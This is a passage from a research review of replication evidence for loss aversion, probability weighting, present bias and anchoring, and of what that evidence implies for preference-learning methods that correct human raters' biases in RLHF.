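The two teams also calculated λ differently. Walasek and colleagues fitted one version of prospect theory to all their data, with the same curvature for gains and losses, whereas Brown and colleagues took each article's own estimate. Those articles define λ in several ways, and the definition can change the answer completely. Suppose a person is just willing to accept a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. If value is proportional to money, and the person weights both halves of the flip equally, λ is 2. If value follows a power curve with an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ is 2^0.88, or 1.84. Now let the exponents differ, at 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses:

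λ = 200^0.8 / 100^0.9 ≈ 1.10

If the researcher records the same amounts in cents, the formula becomes 20,000^0.8 / 10,000^0.9, or about 0.69. The person now looks loss tolerant, although the choice is the same. Brown and colleagues warn about this dependence on units, which disappears if the two exponents are equal. A developer who copies a λ therefore also has to copy its exponents and units.

Averaging across people can create apparent loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam point out that if one person weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another does the reverse (λ = 0.5), their mean λ is 1.25, although the two attitudes are equal and opposite.

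Some studies couldn't have found much loss tolerance even if it were common. Chapman and colleagues discuss an earlier survey of the general population that reported a median λ of 2.38. It offered people 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so participants could not accept the kind of gamble that reveals a λ well below 1. The survey's median also ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on the assumptions made about the equations.

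Brown and colleagues' average draws on far more evidence but depends on how the original studies were designed. Walasek and colleagues' average is more consistent but comes from a small set of experiments.

### Small stakes and the order of the questions

Mrkva and colleagues reported in 2020 that loss aversion appears even when only a few euros are at stake. They offered people coin flips with a possible gain of €6 and a possible loss that rose from €2 to €7. The average λ was above 1 in all their studies of gambles and investments, and above 2.25 in most. Zeif and Yechiam repeated the tasks with 400 people online and got a similar result. Only 23% accepted the flip with a gain and a loss of 6, and the average λ was 1.46.

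Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the list of questions produced much of the effect. In one of Mrkva and colleagues' tasks, each investment could gain $100 or lose a set amount ($10, $25, $50 or $100), and λ was the gain divided by the smallest loss a person refused. Someone who stopped accepting at a random point would get a λ of 10, 4, 2, 1 or 0, for an average of 3.4. (Zeif and Yechiam give 3.47, because they use 1.33 where these amounts imply 1.) People who treat the list as a test might also accept only the first item, which is obviously the best deal.

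Simply shuffling the coin flips lowered the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32. Zeif and Yechiam then ran five studies on 2,001 people, with the flips in random order and the possible losses spread evenly around the gain. Loss aversion disappeared at small stakes:

| Possible gain and loss | Accepted the gamble | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 50.7% and 52.0% | 0.92 and 0.91 |
| $6, real money | 68.5% | 0.64 |
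| $10 | 63.8% | Not estimated |
| $20 | 49.8% | About 1.0 |
| $40 | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100 | 27.0% and 33.5% | 1.45 and 1.64 |

With evenly spread questions, careless answers pull the acceptance rate toward 50% and could hide some loss aversion. But carelessness can't explain why almost two thirds of people accepted the $10 gamble. The real-money result is harder to interpret because participants were risking $8 that the researchers had just given them, and people may take more risks with such money.

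Another check supports Zeif and Yechiam's explanation. Among people who were given the original list of amounts but happened to see the $6 flip first, 53% accepted it. They hadn't yet seen the more generous flips that made this one look poor. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, records the attempt to replicate Mrkva and colleagues as "mixed". That seems fair, since the procedure gave the same result but the interpretation didn't hold up.

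The table is also evidence against prospect theory's equation, which implies that λ is the same for $6 as for $100 if gains and losses have the same exponent. Because loss aversion was weaker at $6, a method that fits λ to choices about large sums will overcorrect choices about small ones. RLHF raters seldom have money at stake, so the $6 results are probably a better guide for them than the $100 ones.

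### Mugs and inertia

David Gal and Derek Rucker doubt that people who refuse to give up something they own are reacting to losses at all. Much of the popular case for loss aversion rests on the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than others will pay. In the best-known experiment, Cornell students who had received a mug wanted more than $5 for it on average, while students without one offered about half as much. Gal and Rucker suggest that both groups may just prefer to leave things as they are.

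In 2018 they reversed the direction of inertia by telling mug owners that their mugs would be taken away, then asking what they would pay to keep them. Owners offered about as much as other people offered to buy a mug, according to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*. Another group later reported a similar result. Zeif and Yechiam also found an endowment effect without loss aversion. In their last study, people asked 1.73 times as much to sell a lottery ticket as they would pay to buy one, yet they weighed gains and losses of about $6 almost equally. The two behaviors had a correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.55 in Mrkva and colleagues' study.

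Eric Johnson, one of Mrkva's co-authors, told Undark that critics can find another explanation for any single case, but that loss aversion explains all of them at once. Without it, he said, researchers would have a "zoo of partial explanations". He also pointed to the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues. Gal objected that a meta-analysis can average effects with different causes without revealing those causes. Kahneman agreed with the critics that loss aversion appears only in some situations, but he still considered the idea useful and found it hard to imagine an experiment that could disprove it.

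Loss aversion can be a useful idea for organizing research without being precise enough to put in an equation. If someone turns down a change that brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 3, a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) above 1.67 would explain the refusal, but so would a dislike of change itself worth more than 2. If the change instead brought a gain of 1 and no loss, someone who was only loss averse would accept it, but someone with that much inertia would refuse. Under a model that includes only loss aversion, that refusal could only mean that the person didn't want the gain. When doing nothing always avoids the loss, the data can't distinguish the two explanations, and a λ fitted to them will include the effect of any inertia.

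### The shape of probability weighting

Probability weighting has more consistent support. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people and every prospect-theory parameter except loss aversion. On a scale where 1 means no distortion, people's sensitivity to differences in probability averaged 0.68 (uncertainty range 0.66 to 0.70). The researchers estimated a 99.2% chance that a new study would find a value below 1.

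The exact curve is less certain. Two common formulas in their data are

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ / δ)

where γ is the sensitivity to probability and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. As an illustration, take Imai and colleagues' averages of γ = 0.68 and δ = 0.98. Both formulas turn a 5% chance into about 12%, close to the 13% that Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives. They turn a 95% chance into 87% or 88%, a milder distortion than Tversky and Kahneman's 79%.

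The two formulas weight very rare events differently. A 1 in 10,000 chance counts as about 0.19% under the first and 1% under the second, a fivefold difference. Ordinary experiments with gambles seldom involve such small probabilities, so they give little reason to prefer either formula.

The average value function is also more curved than the 1992 version. Imai and colleagues' estimates correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, compared with 0.88 for both in Tversky and Kahneman. People's sensitivity to further gains and losses therefore falls off faster than Tversky and Kahneman estimated.

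The way researchers asked the question predicted their estimates better than anything else Imai and colleagues recorded. Compared with simple choices between two options, lists of choices tended to produce less curved value functions and lower sensitivity to probability. Lists in which the probabilities change from row to row tended to give higher sensitivity than lists in which only the guaranteed payment changes, and some of them suggested that people overreact to probability. In prospect theory, preferences don't depend on how researchers measure them, so the theory doesn't predict these differences.

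Imai and colleagues caution that these are correlations between studies, which may differ in other ways. Together, the characteristics they recorded explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. Still, RLHF raters usually choose between two options, so a γ estimated from lists of choices could exaggerate the distortion in their answers, even if probability were relevant to what they were rating.

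### Lotteries without risk

If the measuring procedure matters this much, people may be struggling with the task instead of expressing an attitude to risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested this by removing the risk. He showed people 100 boxes, 90 of which contained $25 while the rest were empty. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, the person received the average amount across all the boxes, $22.50, for certain.

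Nobody has a reason to value the mirror at anything other than $22.50, but on average people undervalued it, just as they undervalued the lottery. With only 10 full boxes, they overvalued both. Across all such tasks, the errors that prospect theory would attribute to probability weighting were 97% as large for mirrors as for lotteries.

Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as large on the mirrors, which paid the average of the boxes for certain, as on the lotteries. In one of these tasks, half the boxes contained −$10 and half contained a positive amount. When that amount was $14, the mirror paid $2, so anyone who chose nothing instead gave up $2. People who made large errors on the mirrors also tended to value the lotteries further from their average payoff, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is mistakes people make when a valuation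 is difficult.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on Oprea's paper, blamed confusing instructions. Three quarters of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn explained how confusion could look like probability weighting. If people pick a price at random between $0 and $25, they will pick $12.50 on average. That is far more than the average payoff from a 10% chance of $25, which is $2.50, and far less than the $22.50 from a 90% chance. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as paying more for the 10% chance than for the 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

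In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea objected to the use of the median. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the *average* valuation of the mirrors deviated from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about three quarters of their valuation errors. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, who made far fewer comprehension errors as they progressed.

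The reply doesn't fully address the point about random prices. A few careless people can move an average without moving the median, and their errors would go in the predicted direction because of where the correct answers lie on the scale. Random answers can't produce the pattern in simple choices between two options, but the evidence from such choices is divided. Data Colada reports that George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences between lotteries and mirrors, while Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated the two almost identically.

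Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted Oprea's basic finding but argued that it supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky drew on general features of perception, such as the way people notice changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels, and never said that the distortions were rational or occurred only under risk. Wakker also cites earlier work in which he and two colleagues used prospect theory to remove these distortions from people's choices and estimate what they really wanted, as bias-aware methods try to do.

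For those methods, Oprea's interpretation would strengthen the case for correcting the distortions, because a mistake in valuing boxes isn't part of what someone wants. But it would make a fixed correction harder to justify. In his experiments, changing how people stated their values had about four times as large an effect as removing the risk. If the size of the error depends on how hard the task is, an estimate from one task may be wrong for another, and a developer would need to measure it again for each interface.

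Researchers also disagree about how to recognize a mistake. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* responds to a 2026 study by Bernheim and colleagues that tested whether a person's uncertainty about a choice is a reliable sign that the choice is a mistake.

### From laboratory choices to other settings

Employers could use loss aversion to make people work harder, if it carries over to their jobs. Under an ordinary contract, a worker might earn $1 for each item produced. Under a loss-framed contract, the same worker starts with $100 and loses $1 for each item short of 100. Someone who makes 80 items earns $80 either way, but a loss-averse worker should try harder under the second contract.

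*A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) combined 26 experiments on these contracts. Loss framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories but by only 0.02 in field settings such as factories and schools.

Ferraro and Tracy think the laboratory estimate was too high to begin with, which would explain what looks like a failure to carry over. Many of the laboratory studies were small, and the pattern of results suggested that researchers had left disappointing ones unpublished. A simple correction for the missing studies lowered the laboratory estimate to 0.02 as well. In their new laboratory experiment, loss framing raised productivity by 0.12 standard deviations, and they detected the effect only among the roughly one in five workers who preferred the loss-framed contract.

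These numbers don't translate directly into a λ, because even strong loss aversion will have little effect on output if workers can't easily change how much they produce. But the experiments show that a developer can't assume that a λ estimated from choices about gambles will predict how people behave at work.

More recent results are mixed. *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (2026), a field experiment at a university, found that students did better throughout the semester and on final assessments when their scoring was framed in terms of losses, and the benefit didn't fade. Earlier studies had reported that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain, but *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2025) found evidence for no difference. In finance, many studies have found that loss-averse people take fewer risks when they consider investments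 one at a time, but *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) notes recent evidence suggesting that the effect may be confined to highly artificial settings.

Probability weighting has a more specific problem, because people in the experiments behind it are usually told the odds. Imai and colleagues excluded studies in which people had to discover the odds by sampling. Many of those studies found the opposite distortion, in which people gave rare outcomes too little weight. Imai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the usual distortion disappeared when people who knew the odds also saw sample outcomes.

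People learn how often a chatbot goes wrong by using it, without being told the odds. Humanline assumes that users give the model's extreme outputs too much weight. If users judge chatbots as they judge gambles they have sampled, they may give those outputs too little weight.

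## Replications of hyperbolic discounting and present bias

The finding that people everywhere value delayed rewards less than immediate ones replicates very well. The evidence for the discounting formulas that preference-learning methods use is weaker. Present bias seems small in choices about money and larger in choices about effort or consumption. Much of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money may come from people's difficulty working out what a delayed payment is worth.

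### Five anomalies in 61 countries

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere saw amounts scaled to local incomes. Later questions changed the amounts, dates or wording to test for five anomalies, which are patterns that exponential discounting at a single rate doesn't predict.

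| Anomaly | Example | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Gain–loss asymmetry | Takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year | 39% |
| Delay–speedup asymmetry | Won't wait a year for an extra $50, but won't give up $50 to get the money a year sooner | 29% |
| Absolute magnitude | Takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but waits a year for $5,500 instead of taking $5,000 now | 20% |
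| Present bias | Takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one | 15% |
| Subadditivity | Discounts more over two separate 12-month waits than over one 24-month wait | 9% |

People discounted the future in every country, and 54% showed at least one of the first four anomalies. Only the present-bias question tests for the reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

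Two of the more common anomalies are as hard to explain with the hyperbolic formula as with the exponential one. Under A/(1 + kt), multiplying both amounts by ten multiplies both discounted values by ten, so a person with a single k who takes $500 over $550 must also take $5,000 over $5,500. The 20% who switched would need a lower k for large sums, and the 39% who wanted to pay early would need a lower k for losses.

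The 15% is a poor estimate of how many people discount hyperbolically. When the choice is between $500 and $550 a year later, a hyperbolic discounter reverses only if k is between 0.10 and 0.11 per year. Someone with a k of 0.3 takes the $500 both times, and someone with a k of 0.05 waits both times. But a person who barely cares which option they get could reverse by chance.

Ruggeri and colleagues tried to match the later amount to each person's earlier answers. In their example, someone prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $600 in a year to $500 now. That person then chooses between $500 in one year and $600 in two. Someone with present bias would wait again, which isn't a reversal, so it is hard to see how this question could reveal the bias.

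The choices were also hypothetical, though this may matter little. In *Time Preference*, Cheung (2024) cites meta-analyses that found no effect of hypothetical rewards on estimates of impatience or present bias.

### Why impatience doesn't imply a hyperbola

A very impatient person can still be consistent over time. Someone who discounts exponentially at 20% a year takes $500 over $550 a year later, whether the $500 comes today or in ten years. As Cheung points out, differences in this kind of patience predict how short-sighted people's choices are in general, but they don't predict that people will give in to temptation or abandon their plans.

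In the 61-country data, Argentina had the highest average discounting score, 14.1 on a scale from 0 to 19, but only 6% of Argentines showed present bias. Germany's average score was 8.0, and 26% of Germans showed present bias. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that people in difficult financial circumstances may show fewer anomalies because they keep choosing the earlier money.

Evidence that impatience falls with delay doesn't establish the hyperbolic formula, because at least three other explanations produce a similar curve. In *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, economists' standard model of present bias, impatience is extra high for the present and constant after that.

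Under *subadditive discounting*, people discount more in total when a long wait is divided into shorter intervals. Suppose a person multiplies a reward by 0.8 for any 12-month wait and by 0.667 for any 24-month wait, whenever the wait starts. For waits that start today, these factors exactly fit a hyperbola with k = 0.25 per year. Given a choice between $500 today and $610 in a year, the person takes the $500, because 0.8 × $610 is $488. If both payments are delayed by another year, the fitted hyperbola predicts that the person will wait for the $610, but they choose the $500 again because the gap is still 12 months.

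A third possibility is that people make *mistakes because the task is complex*. If they find it hard to combine an amount with a delay, they may respond too little to the length of the delay, and so seem too impatient over short waits and too patient over long ones.

Researchers can separate these accounts by postponing both rewards equally, splitting a wait into two, or removing the delay while keeping the calculation:

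| Account | Postpone both rewards equally | Split a long wait into two | Keep the calculation but remove the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | No change | No change | Correct answers |
| Hyperbolic | More patience | No change | Correct answers |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | More patience, but only if the earlier reward was immediate | No change | Correct answers |
| Subadditive | No change | Less patience in total | No clear prediction |
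| Complexity | No gain in patience | Less patience in total | The same errors as with a delay |

Cheung finds surprisingly few studies that run enough of these tests to compare how well the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic formulas fit. He explains that psychologists usually make the earlier reward immediate and vary the length of the wait, which suits the hyperbolic formula, while economists vary whether the earlier reward is immediate, which suits the quasi-hyperbolic one.

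### Discounting without any delay

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) removed the delay from choices about time, much as Oprea had removed the risk from lotteries. In the ordinary version of the experiment, people compared a payment such as $50 in 12 months with smaller amounts paid immediately. In the mirror version, they compared amounts paid immediately with $50 reduced by 4% twelve times, also paid immediately. The reduced payment is worth 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.60, regardless of how a person feels about waiting.

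People undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. In the ordinary version, their annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirror version, where 12 shrinking steps stood in for a year, it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. Even though the mirror choices involved no waiting, fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to them gave a present-bias parameter of 0.85.

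This shows that mistakes can produce the hyperbolic pattern. It doesn't establish that they do so in ordinary choices, where a person considering $50 in a year isn't told to multiply by 0.96 twelve times. But the same people's answers in the two versions had a correlation of 0.34, which is high for this field. The pattern also became stronger when Enke and colleagues wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and set a time limit.

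In another experiment, Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of each choice and repeated some of the questions. When people were sure and consistent, impatience fell with delay only a tenth as much as in the other choices. The researchers infer that errors cause at least 90% of the decline. That seems too confident, because people who are sure of their choices may also have different preferences. Even the choices people felt certain about gave a present-bias parameter of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the others.

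The lists of choices may also create some of the pattern. Each list ran from the full payment down to $2, so someone who switched options at a random row would value a $50 payment at about $26 on average. A payment that shrank once is worth $48, and one that shrank 84 times is worth about $1.60, so random switching would greatly undervalue the first and overvalue the second. Simonsohn raised the same problem with Oprea's lotteries. Such answers would still be mistakes, but they might not occur when people choose between two options.

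Complexity didn't explain all of the present bias, but what remained was much smaller than the shape of the discounting curve had implied. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months later, people's annual discounting fell by 3 to 4 percentage points in each of three experiments, including one that paid in food-delivery vouchers. In the mirror version, the corresponding change made people look slightly *less* patient. The drop in discounting was also no larger when people were unsure of their choices.

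### Following people until the day arrives

Researchers usually test for present bias by asking people about near and distant dates in a single session and assuming they will feel the same when the distant date comes. Asking them again when it comes is a more direct test. Cheung, Tymula and Wang did this in *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards* (2022), with 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families. The students chose between earlier and later amounts of money, healthy food and unhealthy food, first in advance and then on the day the earlier reward was due.

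Students in a study by Cheung and colleagues showed strong present bias for both money and food. A working-paper version reported that they took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the earlier date when they decided on that day. Students' present bias for money was only moderately correlated with their present bias for food, so a parameter estimated from one may not suit the other. Cheung and colleagues suggest that some recent studies found no present bias for money because their participants were better off and had fewer self-control problems.

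These are real reversals, and subadditivity can't explain them, because the gap between the two dates stayed the same. But they fit both the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic formulas. To tell those apart, researchers would have to ask people to choose several times as the earlier date approached. A quasi-hyperbolic person switches only when the earlier reward is available immediately, whereas a hyperbolic person may switch before then.

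### How strong present bias is

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles. All of them used the same method, in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date and earn interest on whatever they leave for later. In the effort version, people divide tedious work between two dates, and a present-biased person puts off more of it when the earlier date is today. A present-bias parameter of 1 means no present bias, and lower values mean stronger present bias.

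The overall average was 0.95 in a model that allows for differences between studies. Because less precise studies tended to report stronger present bias, a sign of selective reporting, Imai and colleagues also tried three corrections:

| Estimate | Money | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by precision | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Average, allowing for differences between studies | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Corrected by extrapolating to a perfectly precise study | 1.00 | 0.99 |
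| Corrected by estimating which results go unreported | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Corrected by relying on the most precise studies | 0.99 | 0.93 |

They conclude that the corrected value is close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. Only two of the three corrections support that range for effort. The third, the extrapolation, leaves almost no present bias for effort either. The effort results come from 24 estimates in nine studies, too few to show which correction is right.

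*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, has since covered 86 studies that used a wider range of methods. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimate the present-bias parameter at 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For other rewards they estimate 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86) and find no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for rewards such as real consumption.

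Present bias is weaker for money in both meta-analyses, but their results differ on whether it exists for money at all. The wider range of methods may explain the difference. If some of the 86 studies inferred present bias from the shape of the discounting curve, mistakes like those in the mirror experiment would have lowered their estimates, and correcting for selective reporting wouldn't remove that error.

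If the result in Reddinger (2025) holds up, standard effort experiments have the opposite problem: they understate present bias in everyday decisions, where people's choices usually take effect. In these experiments, researchers usually carry out only one of a person's many choices, picked at random, so each choice probably won't count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding either two days ahead or when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to count.

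### Why money is a poor stand-in for experience

Theories of discounting concern when people enjoy or suffer something, but people can receive money long before they spend it. Someone who takes $500 now over $550 in a year may have a credit card that charges 20% interest. Paying off $500 of that debt saves $600 by next year, so taking the money now is sensible even for a very patient person. Such a choice reflects the person's interest rate, so it can't show whether they would rather have a good meal today or next year.

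Inflation has a similar effect. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 next year will buy what about $367 buys today. In the 61-country study, inflation accounted for 56% of the variation in countries' average discounting scores. A method that treated every choice of early money as impatience would make people in high-inflation countries appear to care less about their future.

Choices about money can still help predict everyday behavior. In the study of Chinese students, measures of time preference for both money and food predicted drinking and academic performance. Students from low-income families may spend money soon after they get it, which would make money a better stand-in for consumption for them than for people with savings.

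### What a method can safely assume

A method can safely assume that people discount delayed rewards. It also has fairly good grounds to assume that people, on average, give extra weight to immediate consumption and to avoiding immediate effort, but it shouldn't assume that any particular user does. In the 61-country study, individuals differed much more than countries did, so knowing where someone lives wouldn't help much.

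The present bias that a reward model assumes should depend on the type of reward. A present-bias parameter of 0.7 is plausible for food but implies too strong a bias for money. If someone chooses a snack worth 10 to them now over a later reward, and ordinary discounting is negligible, the later reward could be worth up to 13.3 to them with a parameter of 0.75, but only up to 10.6 with 0.94.

The quasi-hyperbolic formula is safer than the hyperbolic one when the data are about money. In a hyperbola, one number, k, sets both how quickly impatience falls with delay and when people abandon their plans. If mistakes exaggerate the fall, a method that fits k to the curve will predict too many reversals, and it may then attribute choices to temptation when they reflect what people want. Evans and colleagues avoid part of this problem by inferring k from a character's path, but their cartoon stories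 don't show that the curve has to be a hyperbola.

Published values of k don't transfer well to short tasks. A k of 0.25 per year is less than 0.001 per day, far too small to explain why someone stops for donuts on the way to lunch. A present-bias parameter can be applied at any timescale, but the modeler has to choose how long "now" lasts. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Augenblick in which delaying a payment by a few hours substantially reduced present bias, so a model that treats the whole day as "now" could miss most of the effect. In ordinary RLHF comparisons, both answers are already on the screen, so a discounting formula usually has no delay to correct for.

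## Replications of anchoring and other judgment biases

Preference-learning methods include discounting in their equations, but they mostly just list anchoring and related biases as mistakes for an AI judge to look for. Anchoring has one of the strongest replication records in psychology when people estimate an unknown quantity. The evidence is much weaker when people put a price on something, which is closer to what a reward model has to learn, and some of the more surprising versions of the effect have failed to replicate.

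### Births, mountains and effect sizes

The main replication is Many Labs 1, reported in *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), which ran the same set of short experiments on 6,344 people at 36 sites. Participants estimated the daily number of US births, the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago, and the distance from San Francisco to New York, each after seeing a figure that was far too low or far too high. All four questions produced a significant anchoring effect at every site.

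Psychologists usually report such results as an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within a group. The usual version is Cohen's d, and Hedges' g is nearly the same but corrects for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.27 means that a random person from the high-anchor group gives a larger answer than a random person from the low-anchor group 58% of the time. This rises to 72% at 0.825 and 96% at 2.42. Klein and colleagues' anchoring effects ranged from 1.17 (distance to New York) to 2.42 (births).

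Correcting for anchoring requires the anchor's weight, which can't be read from an effect size. In the replication's births question, the anchors were 100 and 50,000, and the average estimates were about 3,200 and 26,700. Dividing the 23,500 difference in estimates by the 49,900 difference in anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.47. In the original 1995 experiment, the median estimates were 1,000 and 40,000, for an index of 0.78. The anchor therefore had less influence in the replication, even though Klein and colleagues report a much larger effect size than the original's 0.93. They calculated the two effect sizes differently, and an effect size also rises when answers are less spread out. Across the four questions, the index ranged from 0.25 to 0.52, compared with a weight of 0.10 to 0.19 in the virtual-reality study of platform heights.

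*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, estimates the average difference between high and low anchors as g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). It found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after correction. About 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the effects, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular anchor's effect.

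### Numbers that tell people nothing

The same meta-analysis found smaller or no effects when the anchor was a random number, as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, which is still the textbook demonstration. Effects were also smaller or absent for anchors on a different scale from the answer and for incidental anchors, which are numbers that happen to be nearby but that nobody asks people to consider.

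Incidental anchors have had little or no effect in replications. Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, concludes that their effect in unbiased studies is very small or zero. A much larger replication of one of Critcher and Gilovich's 2008 experiments on them found no effect. Subliminal anchors, which are shown too briefly for people to notice, have also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* lists one replication paper, from 2021, whose two preregistered experiments found no sign of the effect, though they were large enough to detect it if it existed.

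These failures would make sense if people partly treat an anchor as a hint. Someone who has no idea how many babies are born each day might reasonably suppose that a figure shown by a researcher has something to do with the answer. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, lends this explanation some support. Anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer and when people felt they knew more about the subject. But more extreme anchors had more effect, as we would expect if people gave anchors a fixed weight. Someone who was only looking for hints should give an absurd figure less weight.

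The right correction for anchoring depends on how much of the anchor's pull comes from hints. If a rating interface displays a suggested score from a competent AI system, a rater who moves toward it may be taking good advice. Subtracting the anchor's pull would then remove information the rater was right to use.

In the meta-analysis, anchoring was weaker in studies that offered incentives, but the experiment with 1,968 people (also reported in an earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*) didn't confirm the difference. The experiment is better evidence because studies that offer incentives may differ from other studies in many ways. Developers' accuracy bonuses therefore may not protect ratings from anchoring.

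### Prices and willingness to pay

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that arbitrary numbers strongly affect how much people will pay. Each person first said whether they would buy an item, such as a keyboard or a bottle of wine, at a more or less random price between $0 and $99, and then gave the most they would pay. People whose random price was $50 or more offered $25.02 on average, and the others offered $14.24. Ariely and his colleagues concluded that choices may not reveal true preferences, which would be a problem for every method that infers values from choices.

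Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, repeated the second of these experiments with 116 students in Bologna. The students listened to 30 seconds of an annoying sound through headphones. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest saw no anchor. Over nine rounds, everyone then gave the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound again. The average was 19.6 cents after the low anchor and 25.2 cents after the high one. The 29% difference was about half of what the original study found, and it wasn't statistically significant (g = 0.26, confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71). Maniadis and colleagues followed the original study in lowering every answer above 100 cents to 101. Without that step, the averages were nearly equal, at 27.9 cents after the low anchor and 27.8 cents after the high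 one.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson called this a misdiagnosed failure in their 2013 Data Colada post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*. The confidence interval includes zero, but it also includes effects that most psychologists would call medium-sized. Nearly half of the answers were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. Simonsohn also repeats the first of the 2003 experiments in class every year, and the post presents that year's results, for Jerry Seinfeld tickets, as a successful replication. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing conclusions from one small experiment, so the Bologna result is best read as uninformative.

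Other studies of prices disagree with each other. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the results as inconsistent, in contrast to the robust effects in classic estimation tasks. The results may differ because of where the number comes from. Ariely and colleagues' first experiment used the last two digits of people's social security numbers, and so did a successful Swedish replication. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis in 2012, and Ioannidis and Offerman in 2020, rolled dice in front of participants and found no effect. Dice make it obvious that the number is random, but the participants in the dice studies were also selling instead of buying, which could also matter.

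The most informative test comes from Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025). In *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, they repeated an experiment in which an anchor had raised people's bids by 31%. The original design's statistical power, or chance of detecting the expected effect, was 46%. A study with such low power tends to reach significance only when chance has inflated its estimate. Li and colleagues raised the power to 96% and found an increase of 3.4%, with a confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%, which rules out the original 31%. They also estimate that anchoring studies, including replications, routinely have a power of no more than 30%.

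Suppose someone bids $13.10 for an item after seeing a high anchor. A method that corrects for the original 31% effect divides the bid by 1.31 and estimates that the item is worth $10 to them. If the true effect is 3.4%, the item is worth $12.67 to them, so the estimate is about a fifth too low. If there is no effect, the item is worth the full $13.10 and the bid needed no correction.

### Does more time weaken the anchor?

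According to the insufficient-adjustment account, people start from the anchor, move toward a plausible answer, and stop too soon. If this is right, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. A method could then give the anchor more weight when a rater answers quickly. Rating software can easily record response times, and Horter and colleagues cite earlier work that adjusts the rationality parameter using signals such as clicks and time spent.

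Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, formalized the insufficient-adjustment account of anchoring and tested it in four studies with 898 people. Having less time didn't draw estimates closer to the anchor. An older paper that supported the account has also replicated poorly, with one failed replication and one mixed one listed in FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. The mixed one confirmed anchoring, but neither warning people about anchors nor giving them something else to think about changed the effect.

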